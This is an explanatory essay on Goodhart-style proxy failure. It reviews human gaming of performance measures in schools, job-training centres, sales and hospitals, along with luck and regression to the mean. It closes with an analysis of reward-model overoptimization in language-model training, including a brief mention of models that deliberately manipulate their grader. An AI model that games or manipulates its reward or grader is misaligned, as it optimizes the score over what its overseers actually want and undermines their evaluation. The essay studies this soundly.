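Outright cheating cannot account for much of a citywide rise in scores. If 5% of classes had each gained an extra 14.5 points by cheating, about the excess gain in reading of the most suspicious classes, the city's average gain would have been only 0.7 points higher. Undetected mild cheating would add to that. Chicago's scores rose substantially in the late 1990s, partly for reasons unrelated to cheating.

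Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared scores on the Iowa test, which the policy used to decide penalties, with those on a state test that carried none. If pupils had learned more reading and mathematics, scores should have risen on both. State test scores did not rise comparably, and Jacob attributed the Iowa gains largely to test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils.

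This is score inflation, in which results on a high-stakes test improve faster than results on a low-stakes one. It also occurs outside Chicago. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test, and found considerable inflation in several states, including states with quite different testing systems.

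The gap between high-stakes and low-stakes scores shows that the proxy moved away from the goal, but its size doesn't precisely measure false learning. Some of the gain came from effort, and a pupil who tries harder because her promotion depends on the test may show more accurately what she knows, in which case the low-stakes test understates her knowledge. Skills specific to one test are a clearer example of failure. If a test always asks for the area of a rectangle with both sides labelled, pupils can learn to multiply the two numbers and still be unable to answer a question on another test about how much carpet a room needs.

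Jacob also found that Chicago's teachers put more pupils in special education, held some back a year pre-emptively, and spent less time on science and social studies, where results carried little weight. He calls these responses strategic, but that doesn't show the teachers knew they were working against the city's wishes. By judging schools on reading and mathematics, the city had implied that these subjects came first.

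The same problem arises when schools are judged by how many pupils pass. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, point out that this measure rewards extra attention to pupils near the pass mark and gives schools little reason to help those far above or below it. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil from 57 to 61 improves the school's figure, while raising another from 20 to 45 does not, even though the second pupil has learned much more. A principal who cares only about the figure would concentrate on the first pupil, but so would a conscientious one who accepts the official definition of success.

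### Job-training centres that chose when to report

Managers of a United States job-training programme left clearer evidence of their intentions. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained poor people for work. The Department of Labor wanted lasting increases in trainees' earnings, but it could not observe what they would have earned without training. An experiment at 16 centres to find out took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore used a cheap proxy, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their files. Centres that exceeded their assigned standard received modestly larger budgets.

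Staff at the training centres decided when to close a trainee's file. Under the previous programme, some centres had kept files open for two or three years after the last contact, so the department now required them to close a file after 90 days without services. According to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, the centres on average immediately reported trainees who had a job when they finished, reported those who found one later as soon as they started it, and reported those who found none on the last permitted day. If the centres had been required to report everyone on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20 percent lower.

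Suppose a trainee has a job half the time. A report on a fixed day has a 50% chance of recording a success. If the staff may check on three dates far enough apart to be independent, and report her on the first when she is working, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, even though her prospects haven't changed. The staff have picked a favorable moment from a record that fluctuates, much as best-of-n picks the answer that happened to score highest.

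Courty and Marschke rejected the innocent explanation that the delay gave staff time to help people find work, although the department had allowed the 90 days partly for that purpose. They rejected it because of what happened at the end of the fiscal year. By then, each centre usually had some unemployed trainees whose files it could close either before the deadline or after it, when the year's rate would start again from zero.

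Courty and Marschke found that centres doing very well or very badly closed the files of unemployed trainees sooner, while those narrowly above the standard tended to delay. Suppose a centre needs a 64% employment rate to win an award and has reported 100 trainees. If 65 of them have jobs, adding ten unemployed trainees lowers its rate to 59% and it loses the award, so it gains by delaying. If 80 have jobs, it can add all ten and still have 73%, and if only 40 do, it will miss the target either way. In both of those cases, closing the files now keeps them out of next year's figures. A trainee's need for another month of help doesn't depend on how close her centre is to its target, so it doesn't explain this pattern.

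Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether this practice was mere bookkeeping and concluded that it harmed the programme's true goal. The centres that did it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke's interpretation is that watching the caseload for the best reporting date used up resources that could have gone into training. But a simple comparison between centres could show the same gap because centres that train people badly have more need to improve their numbers. The year-end pattern is therefore stronger evidence that managers acted on purpose than the earnings gap is evidence that the practice harmed trainees.

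### Discounts that follow the salesperson's commission

Companies often pay people who sell large business software systems a commission rate on each deal that rises with the total sold in the period. Kwak, who worked in the industry, explains in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) why this encourages salespeople to bunch their deals. Suppose the rate is 3% on the first deal in a quarter, 6% on the second, 9% on the third and 12% on the fourth, and every deal is worth $350,000. A salesperson who closes one deal in each of four quarters earns $42,000, while one who closes all four in the same quarter earns $105,000.

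A salesperson can raise her commission at her employer's expense. If she offers a customer 10% off a $350,000 deal to sign this quarter, the company gives up $35,000. She earns 12% of $315,000, or $37,800, because it is her fourth deal of the quarter. The same deal at full price would have earned her $10,500 as her only deal of the next quarter.

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) measured this behaviour at a leading software vendor. According to Kwak, the data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin worked out how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated how the discount varied with that amount. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing the deal earned them the most. Larkin estimated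 that this cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

A commenter on Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the business disputed this. In his experience, the pressure for quarter-end discounts comes from executives who want to meet quarterly targets. He wrote that a salesperson could seldom grant 30% off without approval from above, and that most of the sales force is below quota in any given quarter and so doesn't receive the higher rates. His explanation fits a general rise in discounts at the end of each quarter. It fits less well with discounts that depend on the individual salesperson's position, because executives would put similar pressure on colleagues in the same quarter.

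Records of suspected gaming may reflect the manager's intent as well as the employee's, because managers may have targets of their own. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used pay data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to a quota. Such managers have a personal reason to keep poor performers on and to lower those employees' quotas. Benson estimated that this interest explained 13% to 15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. A manager who approves a discount for the sake of his own bonus is gaming the pay scheme along with the salesperson.

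A company may also knowingly accept the loss. Kwak suggests that the scheme may still pay for itself by making salespeople work harder, and that experienced staff would see any replacement as a pay cut. Even if the vendor's owners foresaw and tolerated the discounts, the salesperson would still be gaming the scheme, since she knows that moving a deal from one quarter to another doesn't serve the purpose of rewarding sales. But the 6% to 8% would then be part of the cost of the incentive and wouldn't imply that the scheme as a whole had failed.

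### Sorting the behaviours

The table sorts the behaviours in these studies by mechanism and by whether someone could do them in good faith.

| Behaviour | How the link breaks | Could someone do it in good faith? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing wrong answers to right ones | Causal | No |
| Filling in the answers that pupils left blank | Causal | Hardly, though telling pupils in advance to guess is ordinary advice |
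| Practising the format of one particular test | Causal | Yes |
| Moving hours from science to reading | Causal | Yes |
| Giving extra help to pupils near the pass mark | Causal | Yes |
| Placing weak pupils in special education, where their scores may not count | Regressional | Yes, if the pupil needs it |
| Closing a trainee's file on the day she starts a job | Regressional | Yes, if staff were still helping her |
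| Holding unemployed trainees over to protect this year's rate | Regressional | No |
| Discounting a deal to move it into a better-paid quarter | Causal | Hardly |

Most of these are causal failures. The exceptions work by choosing which people or moments are counted. A school can raise its average by no longer counting its weakest pupils, without teaching anyone anything new or changing any answers. Other tactics that Jacob and Levitt mention divide the same way. Some schools fed pupils more calories on test days, which changes how well they perform, and some were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period, which changes who is present.

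Here too, the same mechanism can operate with or without intent. A teacher who drills her class on the test's format and a teacher who changes her students' wrong answers to right ones both raise scores without the learning that higher scores usually reflect, but only the second necessarily knows she is doing so.

Filling in blank answers is hard to classify as deliberate gaming. Jacob and Levitt noticed classes in which almost every pupil's test ended with a long run of the same letter, as if somebody had completed the sheets. The test had no penalty for guessing, so with four options per question, eight random guesses would add two correct answers on average. They left this practice out of their estimates, partly because a teacher could claim to have told the class well in advance to mark "C" for anything unfinished. They also thought it categorically different from changing pupils' answers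 to the correct ones. The pattern is easy to detect, and the scores are too high whoever filled in the blanks, but the answer sheets alone can't rule out that pupils were following such an instruction.

### What an honest person could also have done

Honest managers in the training programme could also have responded to another of its measures, the amount a centre spent per trainee who got a job. Because budgets were fixed, managers could improve this figure only by getting more people into work, and short courses followed by quick placements did that best. Officials dropped the measure in 1990 because it had discouraged longer training. A manager who chose short courses may have believed, with some reason, that the government wanted cheap placements.

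Clustering around a target is ambiguous too. When many workers finish just above the level that earns a bonus, they may have manipulated the result for money, or they may have wanted the satisfaction of reaching a goal. *Kinks as Goals*, a study of accelerating commissions in sales teams, notes that thresholds may have this psychological value. With a lump-sum bonus, both motives predict the same clustering. Larkin's evidence is better than clustering alone because it shows what the salespeople gave away to reach their targets.

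In the more telling patterns in these studies, behaviour varies with something that affects the reward but should make no difference to the goal. Cheating teachers in Chicago treated pupils differently depending on whether their scores counted, training centres kept or released the same kind of unemployed trainee depending on how the year was going, and the discounts in Larkin's data depended on the salesperson's commission. An innocent explanation would have to account for why the behaviour varied with the irrelevant factor. This reasoning is less useful when the reward itself defines success, as a pass mark does. A teacher who concentrates on pupils just below the pass mark is also responding to something that has little to do with learning, but the authorities have told her that the mark matters.

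*A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) proposed a broader method that does not require the researcher to know what the agents are doing. The researcher estimates the correlation between a measure and the true goal before anyone rewards the measure, and again afterwards. If the correlation falls, the researcher infers gaming. Ordinary measurement error should be the same in both periods, so it should not explain a fall. Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with gaming in data from a public-sector organization.

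Suppose again that the goal and the measurement error each have a variance of 1, so the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.71. Once the measure brings rewards, agencies inflate it by differing amounts that are unrelated to their true performance and also have a variance of 1. The correlation falls to 1/√3, or 0.58. But if every agency inflates its figures by the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.71 and the test cannot detect the inflation, however large it is.

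The test cannot show whether people acted in bad faith. If honest teachers each moved a different number of hours into the tested subjects, the correlation would fall, just as it would if they cheated. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) describes a very similar method as a test for distortions. That word fits better, because a falling correlation shows that people's responses weakened the measure but not what they believed about those responses.

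Researchers can also look at how behaviour changes when the measure changes. In 1990 the Department of Labor began to replace the employment rate on the closing day with measures taken over the following three months. Courty and Marschke later surveyed staff at the training centres, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said that their case managers had begun monitoring trainees throughout the three months. Some centres offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances during that time, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until it ended. The administrators were few and answered mostly from memory, but all of them said that after the third month they offered no more placement or counselling and did not contact the trainee again.

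None of this proves deliberate gaming. Childcare can help someone keep a job, and a limited budget means support has to end at some point. But the most likely reason it ended at three months in every case is that the department stopped counting then.

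## How to find failures in organizations that nobody intended

A measure can mislead an organization even when everyone in it is honest, because any score is partly luck, and the scores that lead to rewards and penalties tend to contain the most luck. Nobody has a reason to hide this kind of error, so it is easier to find than gaming. The usual method is to measure the same schools, hospitals or employees again and see how much of the original difference between them remains.

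### A hundred equal schools

Suppose 100 schools all teach equally well. Each has a true average of 70 points, but its score in any one year also includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. An education department ranks the schools and gives the top ten a bonus. The winners average about 77, because the top ten of 100 such scores lie, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The next year's errors are independent of the first year's, so the same ten schools average about 70. On average only one of them is in the top ten again, the same as if the department had picked the ten at random.

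If the department also sent advisers to the bottom ten schools, those schools' average would rise from about 63 in the year of the ranking to 70 the next year, but it would rise just as much without advisers. Someone comparing the two years would credit the advisers with the 7-point gain, and might also decide that the bonus had made the winners complacent. Both conclusions would be wrong, and these mistakes would arise without anyone cheating or changing how they teach.

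Real schools do differ in quality. If true quality varied as much between schools as the error does, the winners would average about 80 in the first year and about 75 in the next, keeping half of their lead, as the formula for separating the goal from noise predicts. So the proportion of a lead that remains at a second measurement shows how much of it was real, provided that nothing else changed in between.

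### How much of a school's improvement is luck

Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, applied this reasoning to elementary schools in North Carolina, asking whether schools that improved one year tended to fall back the next. If scores were pure noise, a lucky year would raise that year's change and lower the following one by the same amount. Suppose the errors in three successive years, e1, e2 and e3, are independent and each have variance v. The two changes, e2 − e1 and e3 − e2, then each have variance 2v. They share only e2, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −v and their correlation is −v/2v, or −0.5.

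If scores also include lasting improvements, independent from year to year and with variance p, the correlation becomes −v/(p + 2v), or −0.5 times the noise's share of the variance of the changes. Kane and Staiger found a correlation of −0.37 for fourth-grade mathematics, so 0.37/0.5, or 74%, of the variance was temporary. Some states preferred to track the same pupils' gain from one grade to the next, because this is fairer to schools whose pupils start out behind. Changes in that measure had a correlation of −0.45, so 90% of their variance was temporary.

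A school's average score in a single year is much steadier than measures of its improvement. Kane and Staiger estimated that temporary factors account for about 13% of the variance in average scores and 39% of the variance in pupils' gains. But average scores are steady partly because they depend on the families a school serves, who change little from year to year, and teachers deserve no credit for that influence. Measuring improvement removes much of this unfairness but is noisier, because the real differences in improvement between schools are small.

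Small schools have the noisiest average scores. The variance of an average over n pupils is the variance between pupils divided by n, so a school with a quarter as many pupils has twice the standard error. The median American elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade. Each year from 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains. By 2000, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools had appeared on the list at least once, 23 times the rate among the largest tenth. The state also sent assistance teams to elementary schools with poor results, and all but one of those schools were among the smallest 40%.

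The average gain did not differ significantly with school size, but the variance of gains among the smallest schools was more than four times that among the largest. Small schools were therefore more likely than large ones to receive either the banquet or the assistance team, without teaching any better or worse. Kane told Education Week (2001) that such systems were "picking out lucky and unlucky schools", which is a fair description of rankings by one-year change but too strong for rankings by average score.

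The temporary part includes more than measurement error. Kane and Staiger's examples range from a dog barking outside during the test, which affects only the score, to a disruptive pupil, who may reduce what a class learns that year. Cheating is also part of it, because the points it adds usually disappear the following year. The 74% therefore isn't an estimate of honest error, though cheating as rare as Chicago's probably contributes little to it.

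Noise can also make a well-meant rule harm the people it is supposed to help. California gave awards to schools only if the school as a whole and every sizeable racial, ethnic or low-income group in it had improved enough. Kane and Staiger compare this to flipping a coin for each group and rewarding the school only if every coin lands heads. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, racially mixed schools were about half as likely to win as schools with a single group, although the mixed schools had improved slightly more. Because minority pupils more often attended mixed schools, the rule reduced their chances of attending a winning school.

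Averaging several years' scores is an effective remedy. Kane and Staiger found that a weighted average of past scores predicted more than twice as much of the variation in later performance as a single year's score did. A simple average achieved more than half of that improvement. Averaging wouldn't help against a teacher who cheats every year, so whether it works is a clue to the cause of the problem.

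### Penalties for unlucky hospitals

In 2010 the United States passed a law that cut payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to hospitals where too many patients were readmitted within 30 days. The readmission rate for three targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, and it fell fastest at the hospitals that Medicare penalized. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, explain why researchers came to doubt that the penalties caused most of the decline.

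Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients, and penalizes those with a ratio above 1. Some exceed 1 because of bad luck, and those tend to improve afterwards without doing anything differently. Joshi, Sood and their co-authors estimated how much of the improvement at penalized hospitals was of this kind. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Do Lower Readmissions at Penalized Hospitals Signify an Effective Policy* describes one test, in which they pretended that the scheme had begun three years early. They took the hospitals with high ratios in an earlier period and followed them over the next three years. For heart failure, the group's average ratio fell from 1.089 to 1.044, almost the same as the fall from 1.086 to 1.038 after the period Medicare actually used. Hospitals with low ratios got worse in both comparisons. The researchers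 also found the pattern when they ran the comparison backwards in time, where no penalty could have caused it.

They concluded that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, explained 74.3% to 86.5% of the improvement at penalized hospitals and 83.6% to 91.8% of the deterioration at the better ones. Ody and Cutler estimate that the remaining real effect is an extra fall of about 0.35 percentage points in the readmission rate at penalized hospitals, or one readmission avoided in every 300 admissions. They also cite Gupta's estimate of about one percentage point. Gupta used the fact that hospitals with poorer patients were more likely to face penalties for reasons that Medicare's formula ignored, and he found that the programme also lowered mortality. The penalties probably did some good, but much less than the first studies suggested.

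A change in paperwork explains another part of the apparent success. Soon after the law passed, Medicare began to accept up to 24 accompanying illnesses on each patient's record instead of 8. Patients then looked sicker on paper, so the health-adjusted readmission rate fell even if just as many came back. Ody and Cutler report that correcting for this halved the estimated fall, to about 1.35 percentage points. This was a causal failure, because the figures improved for a reason unrelated to care, and it required no bad faith. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, adds that hospitals may also have recorded illnesses more completely because their payments depended on it. A hospital that does so is responding to an incentive, but it isn't lying if the illnesses are real.

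Some responses may have harmed patients. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) found that the programme was associated with 1.2% fewer readmissions from emergency departments in cases where doctors would usually admit the patient. That could mean that hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed, or that they had found safe ways to treat patients at home. There is no sign that hospitals simply waited for the 30 days to run out, much as the job-training centres stopped their support when the government stopped counting. If they had, the daily rate of readmission would jump after day 30, but it does not.

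Luck affects which hospitals are penalized as well as how the penalties seem to work. In *Luck of the draw*, Wilcock, Joshi and colleagues (2021) simulated the 2015 penalties 1,000 times for 3,130 hospitals. They estimated each patient's risk of readmission and drew a random number to decide whether the patient was readmitted. In the simulations, hospitals that had escaped a penalty in reality were penalized 23% of the time, and hospitals that had been penalized escaped 21% of the time. Nearly all of this variation came from events after patients left the hospital rather than from which patients were admitted. The simulation may understate the role of luck, because it centred each hospital's results on its actual penalty, which was itself partly due to chance.

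### Why promoted employees disappoint

The Peter principle, from a satirical book by Peter and Hull (1969), holds that employees rise to their level of incompetence. This suggests that companies are bad at choosing whom to promote, but Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, argues that performance could decline after promotion even if a company chose as well as possible.

In Lazear's model, an employee's observed performance is the sum of lasting ability and a temporary component, which may be luck or measurement error. The firm promotes everyone whose performance exceeds a bar. People who clear it tend to have had good luck as well as high ability, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next period. In his extreme case, a firm promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row. One employee in eight succeeds, and when the firm asks the successful ones to do it again, seven out of eight fail.

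A sensible company allows for this by setting a higher bar for promotion. Suppose that an easy job produces 1 + 0.5 × ability and a difficult job produces exactly the employee's ability. The two are equal when ability is 2, so a company that could see ability would promote everybody above 2. If ability and luck are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, an employee with an observed performance of 4 has an expected ability of only 2. The bar should therefore be about 4, and Lazear calculates 4.01. If luck has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the bar falls to just above 2.

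The higher bar prevents bad promotions but not the decline, because the people who clear it were lucky on average. Lazear thinks the higher bar explains why companies rarely demote anyone. The promoted employees are worse than they looked, but on average they are good enough for the new job.

People may also do worse after a promotion because they were working especially hard to get it. Lazear points out that the employees who missed out can help distinguish the two explanations. If promotion depended partly on luck, they were unluckier than average, so they should do better afterwards. If everybody relaxes once the contest is over, the employees who missed out should do worse.

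Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied a failure that luck does not explain, using records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011. Of these workers, 1,553 became managers, and the study judged them by how much they increased their subordinates' sales. In a column for the World Economic Forum (2019), Benson, Li and Shue report that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted that month. Among the promoted workers, though, those who had sold twice as much before promotion added 7.5% less to their teams' sales as managers.

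That negative relationship could arise from a reasonable policy. If a firm promotes people with either high sales or obvious leadership, the weak sellers it promotes will mostly be good leaders, while some of the strong sellers won't be. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline workers, whose promotion depended on whether their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. If firms applied the same standard of managerial potential to everyone, these workers should make equally good managers whatever their earlier sales. The strong sellers among them made worse managers, which suggests that firms had lowered the standard for them.

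Regression to the mean cannot easily produce this result. Noise in the sales figures would make strong sellers less impressive as managers than their sales suggested, but it is no reason to expect them to do worse than borderline colleagues who had sold less. Benson and colleagues also report that mean reversion of Lazear's kind does not drive their findings. A second version of Lazear's model fits the problem better. In it, part of each employee's ability is specific to the job, so a salesperson may excel at selling year after year without having any gift for management.

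Sales figures measure selling well, but different skills matter once a salesperson becomes a manager, so the problem is more like a change of regime than noise. Another year of sales data wouldn't help, just as more readings in calm weather wouldn't reveal that a wind gauge fails in storms. The parallel isn't exact, because the gauge fails only at extreme values, whereas everybody who is promoted changes jobs, including average sellers. But the remedy is similar, because both cases call for evidence about the new conditions. Benson and colleagues found that how often a worker had shared credit for sales with coworkers predicted success as a manager, but firms did not consistently promote people for it.

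Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting the best potential managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30%. That doesn't prove that the firms were mistaken, since the prospect of being promoted for high sales may make the whole sales force work harder. Firms gave less weight to sales when their managers led large teams or when they already paid strongly for performance, so they seem to have considered the loss in managerial quality to some extent. Benson and colleagues also suggest that firms may avoid rewarding shared credit because salespeople could easily trade it. If so, fear of gaming has led firms to rely on a measure that is hard to manipulate but worse at identifying good managers.

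### Copying the winners

Luck does more damage when other people imitate the winners. In 1999 Provincetown had the most improved test scores in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* published a long article about its schools' changes in teaching. According to Kane and Staiger, the number of pupils who had taken the test, 22, appeared only in the detailed table of results. Any school that adopted Provincetown's methods because of that article would have been acting on very weak evidence. Wilcock and colleagues similarly worry that hospitals may abandon good practices after an unlucky penalty or keep bad ones after avoiding a penalty by luck.

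Imitation can spread a bad method even if everybody is trying to teach well. Suppose that ten of the 100 schools use a new method with erratic results. Their true average is 69.2 instead of 70, but their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4. Extreme scores are more common under the new method, so about 2.2 of the top ten schools will be using it, even though students learn slightly less with it. If every school then adopts the method of a randomly chosen winner, about 22% will use the new method in the second year. If they repeat this each year, about 44% will use it in the third year and 75% in the fourth.

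By then the average school teaches less than it did at the start, while the winning scores are higher than ever. At first the winners were only being selected for errors in their scores, but repeated copying has changed what schools do. No teacher has altered an answer, and none needs to know that the method is worse. Averaging each school's scores over several years before others copy its method would slow the spread, because the new method wins only through its larger errors.

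### Luck and gaming in the same figures

These cases suggest that organizations can fail through selection on error, as reward models do, and not only through deliberate gaming. North Carolina's list of 25 schools worked much like best-of-n, since the state picked the highest scores from a set that already existed. People in organizations can also anticipate a score and manipulate it, as the Chicago teachers did.

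The published figures are percentages of different things, so they can't be meaningfully added or compared to find what share of organizational failures each mechanism causes. Kane and Staiger's 74% is a share of the variance in yearly changes, and the 74.3% to 86.5% for hospitals is a share of the improvement in one group. Jacob and Levitt's 1.1% to 2.1% is a share of classrooms, and Larkin's 6% to 8% is a share of a company's revenue.

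Even for a single measure, the share depends on how it is analysed. In the same North Carolina schools, the temporary part was 13% of the variance in average scores but 74% of the variance in changes. For Medicare's penalties, *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* attributes 35% to 48% of the improvement between 2016 and 2019 to regression to the mean, depending on the condition. That is about half the earlier estimate for the same programme. The two estimates covered different years, conditions and groups of hospitals, and a group chosen for more extreme or noisier results will regress further.

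Luck and gaming can also contribute to the same result. The job-training centres that delayed reporting unemployed trainees were those narrowly above their target, and a centre may have been in that position partly because it had a lucky year. Its managers then had a reason to manipulate the figures, and doing so secured the award. The centre would have missed the target if either the luck or the manipulation had been absent, so there is no single correct way to divide credit for the award between them.

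## How to separate the kinds of failure in a reward-model experiment

Researchers who study reward models can measure the goal at every strength of optimization, which nobody could do for Chicago's schools or Medicare's hospitals. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind in 2022, and others have since reused its design and curves, so it is the natural place to start sorting these failures by type.

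In that experiment, smaller proxy reward models were trained on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and the researchers optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as better, so the labels contained none of the random disagreement that human judges would add. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means roughly one standard deviation better than the starting model's average answer.

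The paper gives the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. From 30,000 answers, it picked a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score varies erratically on any one prompt, and a smooth pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also has limits, since it rated the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge.

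### Two curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They tried several formulas and settled on one for each method, using natural logarithms:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises and b sets how strongly the curve bends down.

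These formulas describe the data but do not follow from any theory. Still, the researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to the start, where it gives the curve an infinite slope.

We can find the peak of each curve by setting its slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b × d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, about forty times as many, d is about 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 1.16.

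For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that value of d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20. If the curves held far enough, best-of-n would return to its starting level at twice the peak's d, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Beyond those points, the answers would be worse than with no optimization.

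Larger proxies moved the peak in gold reward to a larger d. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.48 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make overoptimization worse. A version with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence.

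### Dividing the shortfall by type

The proxy scores kept rising roughly in proportion to d while the gold reward turned down, and Gao and colleagues use this to divide the gap between the two scores. In the best-of-n example the gold reward is d − 0.2 × d², so if the proxy score is 1.3 × d, the gap is 0.3 × d + 0.2 × d². They interpret the difference in slope, here 0.3, as regressional failure, and expect the bend, here the 0.2 × d² term, to be mostly extremal. At the gold reward's peak, where d = 2.5, the gap would be 2.0, with 0.75 from the slope and 1.25 from the bend. At n = 60,000 the two parts would be 0.95 and 2.0.

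This division is based on the shape of the curves, and it is less exact than the arithmetic makes it look, because the researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores and a straight line did not fit them well. A better reason to call the bend extremal is that b shrinks as the proxy gets larger. The extremal explanation is that the language model has drifted towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and larger networks plausibly extrapolate better to such answers.

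That explanation also suggests a way to test it. If the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, developers can have people compare some of the optimized model's own answers, train a new proxy on them, and continue from there. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this procedure. Suppose the developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy, and that a and b stay the same. Each round adds (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give:

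gold reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Refreshing the proxy therefore adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, splitting the distance to the old peak into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to about 4.28. The gain comes entirely from the b term, so refreshing would not change regressional failure. The researchers did not run this procedure, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Even without the formula, a decline that disappears when the proxy learns from the new answers was a failure of extrapolation, and one that persists needs another explanation.

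Causal failure is harder to identify from these curves. If the language model learns to add a feature that usually accompanies good answers but does not make them good, the proxy score rises and the gold reward does not change. That widens the difference in slope, as noise does, and Gao and colleagues say that causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their data. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change the suspected feature and keep the rest of the answer the same.

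"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) leaves out adversarial failure on the assumption that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. It also warns that its curves might break down for models that could. The assumption was reasonable at the time, but judging whether it holds for current models requires evidence about models that reason about how a grader will score them.

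### Why ordinary noise cannot bend the curve down

If the goal and the error in the proxy are independent and normal, the expected goal is a fixed share of the proxy, so it rises whenever the proxy does. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for small bounded errors. In their experiment, the gold reward fell while the proxy score was still rising, so they concluded that either the error had some other distribution or another kind of failure was involved.

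The reason is how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose that one answer in ten is good, with a goal value of 1, and the others have a goal value of 0. An answer that scores 2 on the proxy is either good with an error of 1 or poor with an error of 2. If the errors are normal with a variance of 1, an error of 1 is about 4.5 times as likely as an error of 2. The odds that the answer is good rise from 1:9 to 4.5:9, which is a 33% chance. An answer that scores 6 has an error of 5 if it is good and 6 if it is poor. The smaller error is about 245 times as likely, and the chance that the answer is good is 96%.

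The table gives the same calculation for errors with other distributions. With exponential errors, each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times rarer, however large it already is. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often.

| Shape of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 6 | Score of 20 | Score of 100 |
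| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 33% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Exponential on both sides | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Heavy-tailed | 25% | 18% | 12% | 10% |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality. With exponential errors, a higher score adds no evidence of quality beyond a certain point, but it never makes a good answer less likely. Among smooth error distributions, only heavy-tailed ones make the chance of a good answer rise and then fall as the score increases. Distributions with gaps can also cause dips, as in the earlier example of a proxy that was always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low.

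The downturn that Gao and colleagues measured therefore cannot come from light-tailed independent noise alone. "Regressional overoptimization" describes only the part of the effect that makes the gold reward climb more slowly than the proxy score.

### When noise alone is enough

In the last row of the table, an answer that scores 100 is no more likely to be good than an answer picked at random. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so the score gives almost no information about quality. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains this by looking at how the goal and the error add up to a very high score. When both are normal, a very high score most likely includes a large contribution from each. When both are heavy-tailed, nearly all of the score comes from one of them, and if the error has the heavier tail, it is nearly always the error.

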